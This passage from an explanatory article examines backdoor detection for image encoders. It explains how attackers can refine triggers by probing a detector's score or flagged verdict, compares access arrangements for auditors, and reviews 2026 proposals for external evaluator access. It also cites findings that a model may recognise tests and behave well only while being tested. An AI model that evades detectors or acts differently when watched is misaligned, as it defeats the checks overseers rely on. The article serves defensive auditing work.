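Even if an operator withholds all the features and returns only the detector's suspicion score, an attacker can use that score to improve a trigger. Say the detector flags images that score above 0.91, and the attacker tries two versions of a Post-it, which score 0.97 and 0.93. The detector flags both, so a plain verdict wouldn't distinguish them. From the scores, the attacker can tell that the second version is closer to passing and refine it further. DeBackdoor's search for a trigger relies on the same principle.

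Returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" slows this search but doesn't stop it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies attackers who see only the label a classifier chooses. In tests against CLIP with at most 50 queries per image, its method beat an earlier one by 32% in success rate while using half as many queries. The paper also tests the method on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's. These are all ordinary classifiers, but a backdoor detector is a classifier with two labels, so the same kind of search should be possible against it.

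Hiding the score does little against a dishonest supplier, who has the model's weights. The code for many detectors is public, so the supplier can test triggers privately and has to guess only the operator's threshold and reference images. Hiding the score is more useful against someone who contributed poisoned data but never received the trained model. The operator can also limit how many images each customer sends, although an attacker may have several accounts.

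### Four arrangements compared

The last column of this table is about people who misuse what they receive, by copying the model, recovering private images or testing triggers.

| Arrangement | Dishonest supplier or data contributor | Dishonest operator | Dishonest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release of weights | Protects: users can run any detector | Protects: users can run the model themselves | Doesn't protect: anyone can copy the model and test triggers without limit |
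| Embeddings for all users | Protects partly: embedding detectors miss backdoors in the classification head | Doesn't protect, unless something ties the embeddings to the model | Protects weakly: customers can imitate the encoder, and stolen embeddings reveal image content |
| Features for vetted auditors only | Protects: auditors can run most detectors on the images they receive | Protects only if auditors can confirm that customers get the same model | Protects against the public, but not against an auditor who leaks |
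| Detector run by the operator, verdict only | Protects: the detector can use every feature | Doesn't protect: the operator can lie about the verdict | Protects against copying and image recovery; attackers can still test triggers slowly |

"Protects" here means that the arrangement gives an honest party a fair chance of finding the backdoor. Cryptographers have described undetectable backdoors that nobody could efficiently find, even with the weights.

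A proof could strengthen the verdict-only arrangement. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses a small convolutional network to detect faked images, and returns one bit with a proof that the recipient can check in under a second. Generating the proof takes much longer than running the detector, which takes a few milliseconds. For backdoors, the proof would have to cover the encoder and the class it predicts as well as the detector, which is a far larger computation. The customer would also have to know that the detector was good, since a detector that never flags anything could have a valid proof too.

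If an encoder contains no valuable secrets, releasing the weights is the best of the four options, because it is the only one that protects against both a dishonest supplier and a dishonest operator without further checks. For a proprietary encoder, the last two arrangements work better together. The operator would screen every image, and an auditor with the same weights would recompute a random sample of features and verdicts. Sampling would deter the operator from forging results regularly, but it would probably miss a single forgery.

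### The 2026 proposals for outside access

Three publications from 2026 discuss what outside evaluators should be able to see. They concern frontier models in general, and none proposes an interface for finding backdoors in image encoders.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* links its three access levels to three standards in the EU code of practice. The first level, black-box access, matches "best practice". The second adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the responses of safety classifiers, and matches "the state of the art". The third adds full access to activations and gradients, and falls under "more innovative" methods. The paper lists neuron activations among its examples of grey-box access, but its second level doesn't include them. An auditor who wanted attention weights would therefore probably have to ask for the third level.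 No outside evaluator had tried that level on a closed model when the paper appeared in January.

The paper argues that backdoors are easier to detect with white-box access and very hard with black-box access, even if evaluators have the full training dataset. It also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days at every level of access. Two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

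Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives a different reason for reading activations in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It is concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while its internal signals suggested such awareness 6.5% of the time. A backdoored image model poses a similar problem, but it passes tests because they lack the trigger, without having to recognise them. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to intermediate activations, and to have the same kinds of access as a company's own evaluators unless the company can justify a difference.

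The companies' main objections are security and trade secrecy. Even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct its parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Setting up safe access also takes time from staff who may have little experience with it.

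Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address such concerns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they present a matrix of how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. They rate reading a model's internals high for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium for helping someone bypass the model's safeguards. They rate even ordinary queries medium for theft.

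Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023. The complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. They recommend keeping sensitive material in secure enclaves or in environments from which evaluators can't export data, logging evaluators' sessions, and making their credentials expire automatically. *Expanding External Access* suggests interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Apollo agrees that deeper access can be compatible with security, but leaves the technical details to future research.

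Both sides have an interest in this debate, since Apollo would benefit from deeper access in its own work and Google, which develops closed models, supported the RUSI project. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and the high rating for theft probably overstates the risk for a backdoor auditor. That rating covers reading a model's weights as well as its activations, and it mainly concerns theft of the weights. An auditor who received only DetectViT's attention weights for a sample of images would not have a copy of the model that could be stolen.
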